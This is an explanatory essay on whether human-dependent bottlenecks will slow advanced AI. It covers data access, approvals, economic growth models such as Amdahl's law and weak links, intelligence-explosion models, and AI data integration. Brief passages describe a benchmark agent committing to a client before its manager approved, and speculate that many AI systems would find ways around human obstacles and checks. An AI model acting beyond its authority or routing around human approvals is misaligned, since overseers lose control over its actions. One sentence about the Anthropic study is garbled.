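# Whether human bottlenecks will slow advanced AI or be removed

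## What are human-dependent bottlenecks, and what could they slow?

A bottleneck is the step that sets the pace of a whole process. It is human-dependent when a person must do the step, approve it or supply something for it. AI systems now do many kinds of office and research work far faster than people, so these steps take up a growing share of the time AI-assisted work takes. AI researchers, economists and people who install software in companies disagree about whether that will last.

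Suppose a public health institute wants to know whether a vaccine raises the risk of a rare side effect. It gives the job to an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. The agent needs permission to read a database of patient records, which a committee takes nine days to grant. The agent then finishes the analysis in eleven minutes, so doubling its speed would save only five and a half minutes.

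The case is invented, but nine days would be quick. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* reports that approval and access took between 1 and 12 months at the sites in a pilot of the European Health Data Space, a European Union scheme for reusing health records in research. In France, two committees assessed the requests one after the other. In Finland, the research team already had access to the datasets from earlier work on COVID-19, but needed a new authorisation to reuse them. The applicants were human research teams, but an AI agent would have had to wait for the same approvals.

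### Human limits and physical limits

A physical bottleneck is a limit set by matter, energy, computing hardware or biology, and it would remain if no person were involved. Computing power is the usual example in AI research. In March 2024, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, asked five AI researchers to imagine that thirty AI copies replaced each employee of an AI company, with each copy thinking thirty times as fast as a human. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main remaining constraint.

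Drug trials have both physical and human bottlenecks. A drug needs time to act in the body, and some side effects appear only after months. The human steps include recruiting volunteers, getting an ethics committee to meet and having a regulator read the file. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists human drug trials among the experiments that nobody can easily speed up, which seems right for the biological part. But the whole length of a trial isn't necessarily fixed, so any estimate of how much trials will slow AI-led medicine should separate the time the biology requires from the time the human steps take.

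### Five types of human bottleneck

Data access is the permission and practical means to read the information a task needs and to act in the systems that hold it. Sarah Constantin worked at Palantir, a company that gathers its customers' scattered data into one place. In *The great data integration schlep* (2024), Constantin recalls that a software vendor often finds it easier to make a multi-million-dollar sale than to get the data it needs to deliver the product. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how far AI can affect each occupation, has a separate category for tasks where the obstacle is access to a company's internal systems rather than the reasoning, such as answering a question from the firm's own support tickets, logs and customer records.

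Manual processes and the tacit knowledge they rely on are one type of bottleneck. A manual process is a set of work steps designed for people to carry out, and tacit knowledge is what those people know about their work but have not written down. Constantin had heard of a large aerospace manufacturer that kept all its aircraft quality tests as scans of handwritten forms, which nobody could search or analyse. AI that reads images can now do much of that transcription. Tacit knowledge is harder to replace. Constantin's example is a factory dataset with two identical columns. They may record the same sensor, in which case an analyst can safely delete one, or they may record two sensors that happened to agree because the setting that makes them differ was off during that run. The data would look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to ask someone who knows the machine.

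Checking and approval cover cases where a person must inspect a result, answer a question or agree to an action before work can continue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents working for the same person, which may both pause with a question at the same moment, so one question has to wait. Waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the company's study of its own workforce. However, an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, and *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

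Laws and institutional approval requirements constrain the manager as well as the agent. *From concept to approval* describes a Belgian pilot study that set out to link genomic data with health surveys and other records. The researchers first submitted the study to an ethics committee in March 2023. They spent much of the following year finding out which data existed and what the law required, and resubmitted a revised study only in December. The ethics committee approved it in March 2024, after a final review of about three months, and a second body, responsible for information security, agreed that May.

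AI systems learn from human-made training data: text, computer code, images and people's judgements of the systems' answers. People produce it at human speed. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), names a shortage of high-quality data as a possible obstacle to further progress. It also says that developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training systems on data that the systems generate themselves as they act in simulations and in the real world.

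A delay can belong to more than one type. The nine-day wait in the vaccine example is a data access problem for the institute, but the committee may also be applying a privacy law it cannot change. The type matters because the remedies differ. For example, software that reads application forms faster would not change a law that requires two committees.

### Three things that could slow down

People who argue about human bottlenecks often conflate the development of better AI, AI's effect on the economy, and what a superintelligent system could itself do. A bottleneck can seriously limit one of these without affecting another.

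AI companies develop better AI largely with their own code, computers and models, so a hospital's ethics committee hardly affects them, though a shortage of human-made training data might. The fastest scenarios also begin with AI development. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, the improved AI is better at making further improvements, and progress accelerates without more computing hardware. This may not happen even if AI can do all the research. According to Forethought, each doubling of research effort must yield at least a doubling of performance, over many rounds. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation achieves only a further 1.5-fold improvement, the acceleration fades.

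The economic effect depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy together with the changes to organisations, law and habits that it requires. The hospital committee and bodies like it matter a great deal here. Constantin argues that an AI meant to invent things for industry needs the private research data of manufacturers and drug companies, and that the AI's supplier must start almost from scratch with each new client. These obstacles could remain even if AI itself improves very quickly, so laboratories could have extremely capable systems while many firms are still negotiating access to data such as maintenance logs.

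Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best people, or large organisations of people, at almost all thinking tasks. It is unclear how much such a system could achieve if people were slow to help or refused. One reader of Constantin's essay objected that a sufficiently capable AI would not need to work through existing companies, because it could learn from published papers and public datasets and run its own experiments with robots. Another replied that the essay was about the economy before superintelligence. The objector agreed, but expected superintelligence to arrive perhaps a few months after human-level AI. The two sides could therefore accept every fact in the essay and still disagree about how much those facts matter. Physical limits would also apply to a superintelligent system. Genewein and colleagues say that it would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be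 certain it would cure ageing.

### Delay, lower rate and lasting cap

The word "slow" is also ambiguous. Suppose AI would otherwise double an industry's output in ten years. A one-year delay moves the doubling to year eleven but doesn't set growth back any further. A bottleneck that halves the growth rate moves the doubling to year twenty, and the gap keeps widening after that. A cap at one and a half times today's output prevents the doubling altogether.

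Waiting for a permit usually delays a study without changing it. Constantin's account of data integration instead describes a lower rate of progress, because the work of negotiating for data and cleaning it grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data and recurs with every new source. The researchers Forethought interviewed also described a lower rate, but with a physical cause. They guessed, with great uncertainty, that 900 times as much research labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster.

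Lasting caps are harder to identify. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* describes how researchers following up two medical trials asked eight agencies for records on people who had consented. Seven agreed, but New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development declined because it lacked the capacity for so large a task. The refusal was final for that study, but better software might remove the need for more staff. It can also take years to tell a delay from a cap. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* describes a set of requests for which the data were still unavailable at most of the participating sites after more than two years. One Danish request had received no response.

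### Four ways a human bottleneck can end

Software can take over some of the work of approving access to data. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes a system in which a language model compares each request for a company's data with the relevant contracts and policies, and lists possible violations for the data's owner. The owner still approves or rejects the request, so the system automates only the reading. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* proposes that data holders state their access conditions in a form that software can process. That might shorten approvals that now often take many months.

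An organisation can instead redesign the process so that the slow step no longer holds up the rest. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. All 58 companies were customers of one supplier and had already chosen to adopt AI.

Someone can bypass an institution that is a bottleneck. For example, an AI developer that cannot get a drug company's laboratory records could build an automated laboratory and produce its own records, at least for experiments that robots can handle.

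The last route is to drop the step. Some firms let AI agents change live software systems after automated tests alone, with no human review. But firms can also bring back a step they have dropped. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a trade survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed this for certain changes, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Two survey waves a month apart are weak evidence of a trend, since different firms may have answered.

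### The two positions

On one view, human bottlenecks will slow even very capable AI, because greater intelligence does not remove the reasons for them. A chipmaker that keeps its factory data off the internet for fear of espionage has more reason to do so as AI becomes more capable, and a bank still wants a named person to answer for each grant of access. Skill at the task does not resolve these concerns. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as staff in a simulated company, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but 69.7% of the organisational ones. One agent rebuilt an advertising schedule correctly but then offered a client a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. Businesses adopted computers only as fast as executives decided to buy them and staff found uses for them, one at a time, and Constantin expects AI to spread at the same "speed of human adaptation".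 Some limits may be permanent; *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that where innovation depends on people's lived experience, "no foreseeable AI capability dissolves" the constraint. Even Forethought, which expects a century of technological progress within a decade, thinks that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will still hold back good decisions.

The opposing view is that the more AI could do without a human bottleneck, the more is lost by keeping it. Genewein and colleagues observe that thinking tasks that still require people would become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate them. There would be plenty of labour to do this, since AI can clean the data, draft the access request and rebuild the process around itself. One software worker who commented on Constantin's essay expected companies to have channels for sharing their core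 data within a few years at most. Firms that refuse to make such changes will have to compete with firms that make them. Forethought argues that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine stood still. Where experiments are scarce, AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human research into choosing and analysing the best ones, and robots could later carry them out. A million AI systems that are faster and better coordinated than any company would also probably find new ways around human obstacles.

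## How much can one slow human step hold back a fast system?

In the vaccine example, the agent waited nine days for permission and then worked for eleven minutes, so making the agent faster hardly helped. Amdahl's law describes this limit. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that they can work on at the same time. The same arithmetic applies when the slow part is a person.

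### Amdahl's law

Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let h be the share of that time that needs a person. AI does the other steps N times faster than before, so they now take (1 − h)/N, while the human steps still take h. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/N)

As N grows, (1 − h)/N shrinks towards zero. The speed-up gets closer and closer to 1/h but never passes it.

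Suppose a job takes 100 hours, of which AI can do 80 and a person must do 20. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the 80 hours become 0.8 and the job takes 20.8 hours, a speed-up of 4.8. Making the AI another ten times faster saves only 43 minutes, and the speed-up can't exceed 5 however fast the AI becomes. Removing half of the human work instead would cut the job to 10.8 hours, a speed-up of 9.3. In the Claude sessions at Anthropic where waiting for people took 80% of the elapsed time, even an infinitely fast model would have shortened the sessions by only a fifth.

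Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job whose steps happen one after another and whose human part doesn't shrink. Real work can differ in each of these ways. If one person runs several jobs side by side, AI can work on one while the person deals with another. Each job still takes roughly 20 hours or more, but the person completes five jobs in 100 hours instead of one. People also use faster machines to take on bigger jobs, which is the point of Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl. If a person could direct any amount of AI work in 20 hours, the AI could spend the remaining 80 hours doing work that used to take 8,000.

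Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that bigger jobs usually need more human work. Liang treats a job as a long series of small decisions. The person has to specify the decisions that the agent cannot predict, inspect the output, correct errors and divide up the work. Each of these tasks grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a job twice as large takes twice the human effort. Liang acknowledges more or less assuming this result. Automatic tests or proofs can replace much of the inspection, but the person still has to specify the unpredictable decisions, so the effort stays proportional to the size of the job. Liang thinks the result is most likely to fail if agents learn what the person wants as they work.

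Even where human effort stays proportional to the size of the job, a better agent can greatly reduce it. In Liang's simulations, human effort per decision falls from 1.05 units when the agent can infer nothing about what the person wants to 0.06 units when it can infer 99% of it. By Amdahl's law, that reduction would raise the maximum speed-up about 17-fold.

### Complements and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that every step is needed in a fixed amount, but in an economy, people can use more of something when it becomes cheaper and less of something else. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily they do so. If the output of one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to that of another, buyers increase their use of the first relative to the second by σ%. Two tasks are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, extra units of one are worthless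 without the other, as with left and right shoes.

Economists often combine tasks with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two equally weighted tasks with outputs A and B, total output Y is:

Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

With an elasticity of one half, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B both start at 1, Y is also 1. Total output rises to 1.82 if AI multiplies A by 10, and to 1.98 if it multiplies A by 100. As A grows without limit, 1/A approaches zero and Y approaches 2, so increasing the output of one task can at most double the total.

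The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. The limit rises from 1.35 at an elasticity of 0.3 to 8 at 0.75, and there is no limit at 1 or above.

The limit also depends on what happens to the people who used to do task A. The calculation above holds B fixed, which assumes they don't move to task B. If equal numbers of people did each task at the start, and everyone now does B, then B doubles and the limit rises to 4.

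### Baumol's cost disease

When complementary tasks improve at different speeds, spending moves towards the slow ones. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and it is now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work, so a concert becomes more expensive relative to a manufactured good. If people want concerts as well as goods, they spend a growing share of their money on concerts.

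In the CES example with an elasticity of one half, task A starts with half of all spending, but its share falls to about 1% after its output has risen 100-fold. A further 100-fold rise adds only about 1% to total output, because nearly all the spending is on task B. From then on, the economy grows roughly as fast as B improves.

Computers seem to have followed this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over half a century, the number of transistors on a chip grew 50-million-fold, but this mostly made computers better at tasks they already did. AI that takes over tasks from people could reverse the decline, because income that now goes to workers would go to machines.

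### The weak-link argument

A weak link is a necessary task whose slow progress limits total output no matter how much other tasks improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that weak links largely explain why economists forecast much less growth from AI than AI researchers do.

In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines take over tasks one by one on an assumed schedule. According to Jones and Tonetti, the three economists concluded that bottlenecks may hold growth down, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

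Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the argument to a laboratory that has a fixed budget, takes the prices of machines and researchers as given, and must complete a set of complementary tasks. If AI becomes 1% better at the tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1% times the machines' share of the budget. When machines account for a fifth of spending, the gain is 0.2%. The machines' share falls as they improve, so each further 1% improvement speeds up research by less. Progress then depends increasingly on whether AI can take over more of the tasks.

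In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. In a May 2026 talk, Jones said that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. Under the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, with 20 equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited output of 17 tasks raises the total about 2.3-fold if the other three are unchanged.

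Jones and Tonetti estimate what this might mean for the US economy. They assume a fixed set of essential tasks with an elasticity of 0.3. In their model, a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch permanently to the machine once it is cheaper. New ideas improve machines, and automation speeds up the production of ideas.

Some of their estimates hold everything else constant. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. They estimate that all the thinking work someone could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of the economy. Unlimited output of that work would raise total output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple it at 0.75. These estimates also ignore what displaced office workers would do next.

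They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across US private business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is a mathematical result rather than a forecast, and means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

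These figures are still changing. In the version Jones presented in May, growth in the fast case reaches 13%. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) dates that figure to 2040 but forecasts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for.

A permanent weak link makes a large difference to growth, but perhaps only after a long time. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people themselves improve. In their slower simulation, though, growth looks the same for 75 years whether people must always do those tasks or machines eventually do everything. Steady growth over the next few decades would therefore be weak evidence about whether people will always have to do some tasks.

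The historical estimates behind the simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They estimate from its answers that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

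The rule that a task switches to machines once they are cheaper also fits some tasks better than others. A factory may replace a welder on that basis, but an institute cannot replace its ethics committee just because software costs less. Steps that the law reserves for people would have to count as part of the permanent human share, which is hard to estimate from the historical data.

### Bottleneck work and physical tasks

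The economist Pascual Restrepo defines bottleneck work more strictly in a 2025 model, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) restates and extends. A type of work is a bottleneck if the economy's output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the output gained from one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Live theatre would not be a bottleneck if the economy could grow without limit with today's number of performances and an extra performance never became much more valuable.

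Restrepo assumes that AI can do any human task given enough computing power, so AI eventually does all bottleneck work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of total income approaches zero as computing power grows.

Bara drops the assumption that all kinds of task take about the same amount of computation to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, often take machines far more computation than things people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara supposes that no amount of computation can automate some essential physical tasks. In that case, people keep doing those tasks and receive a constant share of income.

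Yet these tasks never cap total output in Bara's model, because it combines thinking work and physical work with an elasticity of exactly 1. If each gets half the weight, 20% growth in computing power adds 10 percentage points to economic growth, however slowly the physical work improves. With an elasticity below 1, the physical tasks would eventually cap output. So work can be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition and only slow growth, without capping output.

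In Bara's numerical example, where physical tasks can be automated, AI can do the thinking work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The physical work takes that long to automate partly because Bara assumes that computing power grows by 22% a year. If it doubled every year, AI could do the physical work after about 27 years. Until AI took over the physical work, people would be the bottleneck, but only because robots were too expensive to run.

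### If the human share keeps shrinking

The main reply to the weak-link argument is that the human share of the work may shrink. In the 100-hour job, people do 20% of the work, so the maximum speed-up is 5 times. If the human share halves every year, the maximum doubles each time, to 10 after one year, 20 after two and about 5,000 after ten.

The actual speed-up would be much smaller unless the AI also became faster. After ten years, the person's part of the job would take just over a minute. An AI that still worked 100 times faster than people would need an hour for the rest, so the whole job would be about 98 times faster than at the start. By then the limit would be the AI's speed and the computers it runs on.

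Jones and Tonetti already allow for a shrinking human share of tasks. They estimate that people did 67% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, while growth stayed close to 2% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a pace that halves the human share every 41 years. At the computer industry's pace of about 4%, the share would halve every 17 years. By their approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if the initial pace of automation is above roughly 1.75%, so the US economy has been just below the threshold. In their simulation, the explosion takes about four decades even when the pace is more than twice that threshold.

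*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that automating only part of research could be enough. It models a network of research fields in which advances in one field help the others and higher output pays for more research. Both effects work against the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

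The result depends on research fields helping one another and on money flowing back into research. Trammell and Korinek, who review models of this kind, find that automating research may not transform growth by itself. Automating production transforms growth much more reliably, because machines can then build more machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise includes a loop in which higher output pays for more computing power and data. This may relieve a shortage of either, but money helps less when the missing input is legal permission.

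Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out what happens if the human share shrinks too slowly. The model covers AI research alone, with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed computing hardware. Research tasks are complements. As AI technology improves, AI can do more of them, but people always have to do some. The researchers whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks that remain. If L is the number of researchers and h is the share of tasks that only people can do, then even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed:

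L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of zero, the ceiling is L/h, as in Amdahl's law. At higher elasticities, the ceiling rises faster than the human share falls. For example, at an elasticity of one half, halving the human share quadruples the ceiling.

A higher ceiling does not guarantee accelerating progress, because each advance in AI takes more research than the last. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of total research effort must more than double the ceiling. With each doubling of effort, the human-only share would have to fall by more than half at an elasticity of zero, or by more than about 24% at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. If the share falls by less, human tasks account for more and more of the cost of research. AI would still improve, but its rate of improvement would decline towards zero, even if AI became extremely efficient at its own tasks.

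Tadepalli estimates that the share of work only people can do is falling fast enough. The estimate relies on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. From the mix of task lengths in these tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that comes from growing computing power, Tadepalli finds that each doubling of research effort still cuts the human-only share by about 60%, far more than the required 24%.

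The condition on humans held in 85% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs. But the cost of AI labour must also fall fast enough, because the model holds computing hardware fixed. Both conditions held in only 49% of simulations, and Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which most of the researchers Forethought interviewed named as the main constraint.

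Tadepalli's measure of the human share is also narrow. It counts work as automated once AI can complete tasks of that length, but waiting for a colleague's approval is hard for AI for reasons unrelated to length. An AI system that can finish a month-long project may still have to wait for access to the data. The estimate therefore measures how fast AI is becoming able to do research tasks, and the human share in practice could fall more slowly.

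### Which numbers decide the outcome?

How much people hold back a fast system depends on the human share, how quickly it shrinks and how well other inputs can replace human work. The table applies Tadepalli's ceiling to different human shares and elasticities. Each figure is the most that people and unlimited AI could produce together, as a multiple of what the same people could produce alone.

| Share of tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
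|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 367 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 400 | 2,170 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

With a human share of 20%, the ceiling ranges from 5 to 62 depending on the elasticity, and nobody has measured the elasticity between individual tasks well. Jones and Tonetti infer their elasticity of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace labour with machinery in general. For AI research, Tadepalli cites estimates ranging from computing power not replacing researchers at all to replacing them quite easily.

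The estimates of how fast the human share shrinks are even further apart. Tadepalli calculates that software progress alone halves the human share of AI research about every seven months, while in Jones and Tonetti's history of private business the share halves every 41 years. Part of the gap is real, since AI research happens on computers and much of the economy does not. But Tadepalli's figure is based on AI systems' scores on test tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's on the work firms actually handed over to machines, which also required money, reorganisation and permission.

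Automating or dropping a bottleneck step reduces the human share. Redesigning the process so that other work can continue without the step raises the elasticity, because the human work becomes easier to replace. Better AI reduces the human share directly only where people do a step because machines can't. It doesn't shorten the wait if, for example, a committee that meets once a month has to approve each use of patient records.

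## Why is it so hard to get AI the data and access it needs?

The wait for data often continues after a committee approves access. An AI agent allowed to read a company's records may find that nobody has put them in one place, or that only a few employees know what they mean. Sarah Constantin's 2024 essay on data integration, which draws on her work at Palantir in 2016 and 2017, explains why these problems are so common. She divides data integration into four steps: obtaining the data, digitising whatever is still on paper, cleaning it, and setting up computers that store it and answer queries.

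### From the factory floor to a dataset

Data can be hard to get even inside one building. Each machine in a chip factory probably stores its own data, and the team that runs one machine may be unable to see the data from another. Engineers have used measurements to control production for nearly a century, but they usually track only a few variables. The machines record far more data, and companies tend to ignore or delete the rest because nobody knows whether it matters.

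Lab notebooks, quality reports and work orders may exist only on paper or as scans, so someone has to digitise them before software can search them.

Cleaning means putting the records into one consistent form. Much of it is dull work, such as removing stray commas or filling gaps by a fixed rule, but some of it needs judgement. For example, one reader, a software engineer at a clinical research company, told Constantin that doctors who design drug trials sometimes insist on recording "Investigator Decision" as a reason for stopping a patient's treatment, although the standard list has only "Physician Decision". The US drug regulator accepts only the standard terms, so someone has to convert the entries later. A trial that doesn't enforce standard terms from the start can need thousands of extra hours of cleaning. Another reader had worked at a hedge fund where staff spent a lot of time cleaning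 financial data, even though the specialist suppliers who sold it had already standardised it.

The last step is to give people and software a way to use the result. Even an unusually modern manufacturer may only export its data to a spreadsheet. Large software suppliers sell systems meant to hold all of a company's records, but setting one up often takes a year or more, and some companies specialize in helping customers do it.

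### Why people withhold data

Companies often have good security reasons for withholding data. Drug companies keep some trade secrets even from their own departments, which makes it hard to build a dataset that spans several departments. Each department in a large company may have its own security policy, and some policies contradict each other, so no way of combining the data satisfies them all. Constantin worked with one company that made potential suppliers spend more than $1 million on an ultra-secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything.

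Employees also have personal reasons not to provide data or access. Some fear that a new data tool will replace them or make their work look bad. Others don't want to help a rival department, or are too busy to spend an afternoon setting up a supplier's software.

Palantir dealt with this by placing at least a third of its staff at customers' sites, where they installed the software, trained its users and negotiated for data. By Constantin's account, the company sold only to businesses in serious trouble, because their executives had a strong reason to force changes through. Its staff won over front-line workers by making their jobs easier. The executives and front-line workers then pressured the managers in between, who often saw an outside supplier as a threat to their territory. Constantin considers this method almost impossible to automate.

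One of Palantir's customers employed about ten data scientists to produce a single risk score for another department. The head of that department didn't believe in probabilities and threw the score away. An AI system with access to every database in the company might never have found out why, because the reason was one person's opinion.

AI can take over part of the negotiation by filling in security questionnaires, comparing the departments' policies and pointing out where they conflict. But as AI becomes more capable, employees have more reason to fear for their jobs, so their resistance could grow.

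One reader replied that a company can give an AI system at least as much access as it gives its employees, so if hiring thousands of excellent workers would transform the company, deploying thousands of AI agents should too. This is a good answer where an ordinary employee's access is enough for the job, but it helps less when the task needs records from several departments, which few employees can see. Companies also have a rough idea of how much damage one person can do with a login, and that idea may not hold for software that reads and acts far faster.

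### How well can AI clean data?

Constantin tried ChatGPT and Claude on data cleaning in 2024 and found them disappointing. Repeatedly asking a model to put a file into the right format took longer than writing a small script. Language models have since improved at this work, as she expected.

ELT-Bench, a 2025 test, measures whether AI agents can extract data from several sources, load it into one database and transform it into the tables an analyst needs. At first, the best agent got only 3.9% of the final tables right. In 2026, ELT-Bench-Verified repeated the test with newer models, which largely solved extraction and loading and did much better at transformation. Many of the remaining failures came from faults in the test, such as ambiguous instructions and errors in the answer keys.

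Constantin's two identical columns of sensor readings are also ambiguous, because they may or may not be duplicates. A better model still couldn't tell from the columns alone, but it could look for a wiring diagram or an old maintenance report, or ask someone to run the machine with the relevant setting switched on. Each of these requires more access, and if the diagram is out of date, the agent still has to ask the technician. So less human work remains than in 2024, but an agent that cleans a thousand tables overnight may leave a list of questions that takes the technician a week to answer.

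But once the technician has explained the two sensors, an agent can record the explanation next to the data, and nobody needs to ask again until the machine changes.

### Do human surroundings bloat AI systems?

AI systems contain a lot of software that has little to do with intelligence. Connectors link a model to particular programs, screen-reading tools let it use pages designed for people to read, converters turn one file format into another, and permission layers control what it may see or change. One view is that this software is bloat, which AI needs only because people designed the systems it works with for their own use, and that each layer adds delay, cost and opportunities for error.

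Suppose an agent has to add up a company's 1,000 overdue invoices, and the accounting program shows 25 per page. An agent that uses the screen has to take a screenshot of each of the 40 pages, interpret it, decide where to click and wait for the next page to load. If it reads each page correctly 99.5% of the time, it has only an 82% chance of reading all 40 correctly. An agent with access to the database can get the total with one query, which would normally take less than a second and wouldn't require reading any screenshots.

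But the form may contain rules that exist nowhere else. The accounting program might stop a clerk from approving a payment above a certain limit, or record who approved it. An agent that writes directly to the database would skip these checks unless someone had also built them into the database.

Better models have already made some layers unnecessary. Older automation software replayed a fixed series of clicks and failed when a button moved, but a model that can interpret the screen can look for the button. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, people complete about 72% of the tasks. The best model completed about 12% in 2024, and leading models overtook people in 2026. Models that read images have also replaced many of the separate programs for turning scanned forms into text. Some files still need format converters, but an agent can write one for a single file and then discard it,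 so no engineer has to maintain it.

Shared standards also reduce duplicated work in connecting AI to company systems. Connecting ten AI applications to 50 systems could take 500 separate connectors without a standard, but only 60 adapters with one, because each application and each system needs only its own. Anthropic published one such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A small program called an MCP server describes, in a standard form, what an agent can do with a particular system, such as "search customer records". The agent reads the description and sends a request, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

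Even with MCP, someone still has to decide who may use the customer records, explain what their columns mean, give the server a login and set its limits. These permission layers would be useful even in an economy run entirely by AI, because two companies' agents would have no more reason to trust each other than their owners do. The bloat claim is right that screen-reading and much format conversion are leftovers from human work, but it goes too far if it includes every control on an agent. Removing the technical layers also saves little time when most of the delay comes from waiting for permission.

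### Does missing information limit business use?

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) looked for signs of this problem in one million requests that business customers' software sent to Claude in August 2025. For each type of task, it compared the average length of the material customers supplied with the average length of Claude's answer. Tasks with 1% more material had answers that were only 0.38% longer. At that rate, tasks with answers twice as long have about six times as much material.

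Longer answers tended to come from more complex tasks, such as designing experiments or revising business plans. Customers pay for the text they send as well as the text they receive, so they have little reason to send more than the task requires. The report therefore suggests that access to information may limit the use of AI for complex work more than the models' ability does. To reorganise part of a large program, Claude may need to read all the program's code, which a software company normally keeps in one place. To plan a sales strategy for a major customer, it may need a company's sales records and information that account managers and outside contacts have never written down.

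The 0.38 figure is weak support for such a broad conclusion. It compares different tasks, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company supplied more information for the same task. The report also mentions that some models perform worse with very long inputs, which would produce a similar pattern. And the data include only requests that customers sent, so they leave out any task a company gave up on because it couldn't gather the records.

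High prices do not seem to be the main obstacle. The report estimates that, among otherwise similar tasks, a 10% lower cost would raise use by only about 3%.

Later in the series, Anthropic found that business customers' use became more concentrated among certain tasks between August and November 2025. Companies may have first automated the work whose information is easiest to supply, or the models may have improved most at those tasks. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful answers. They may have learned what background to include, although people who get good answers are also more likely to keep using the product.

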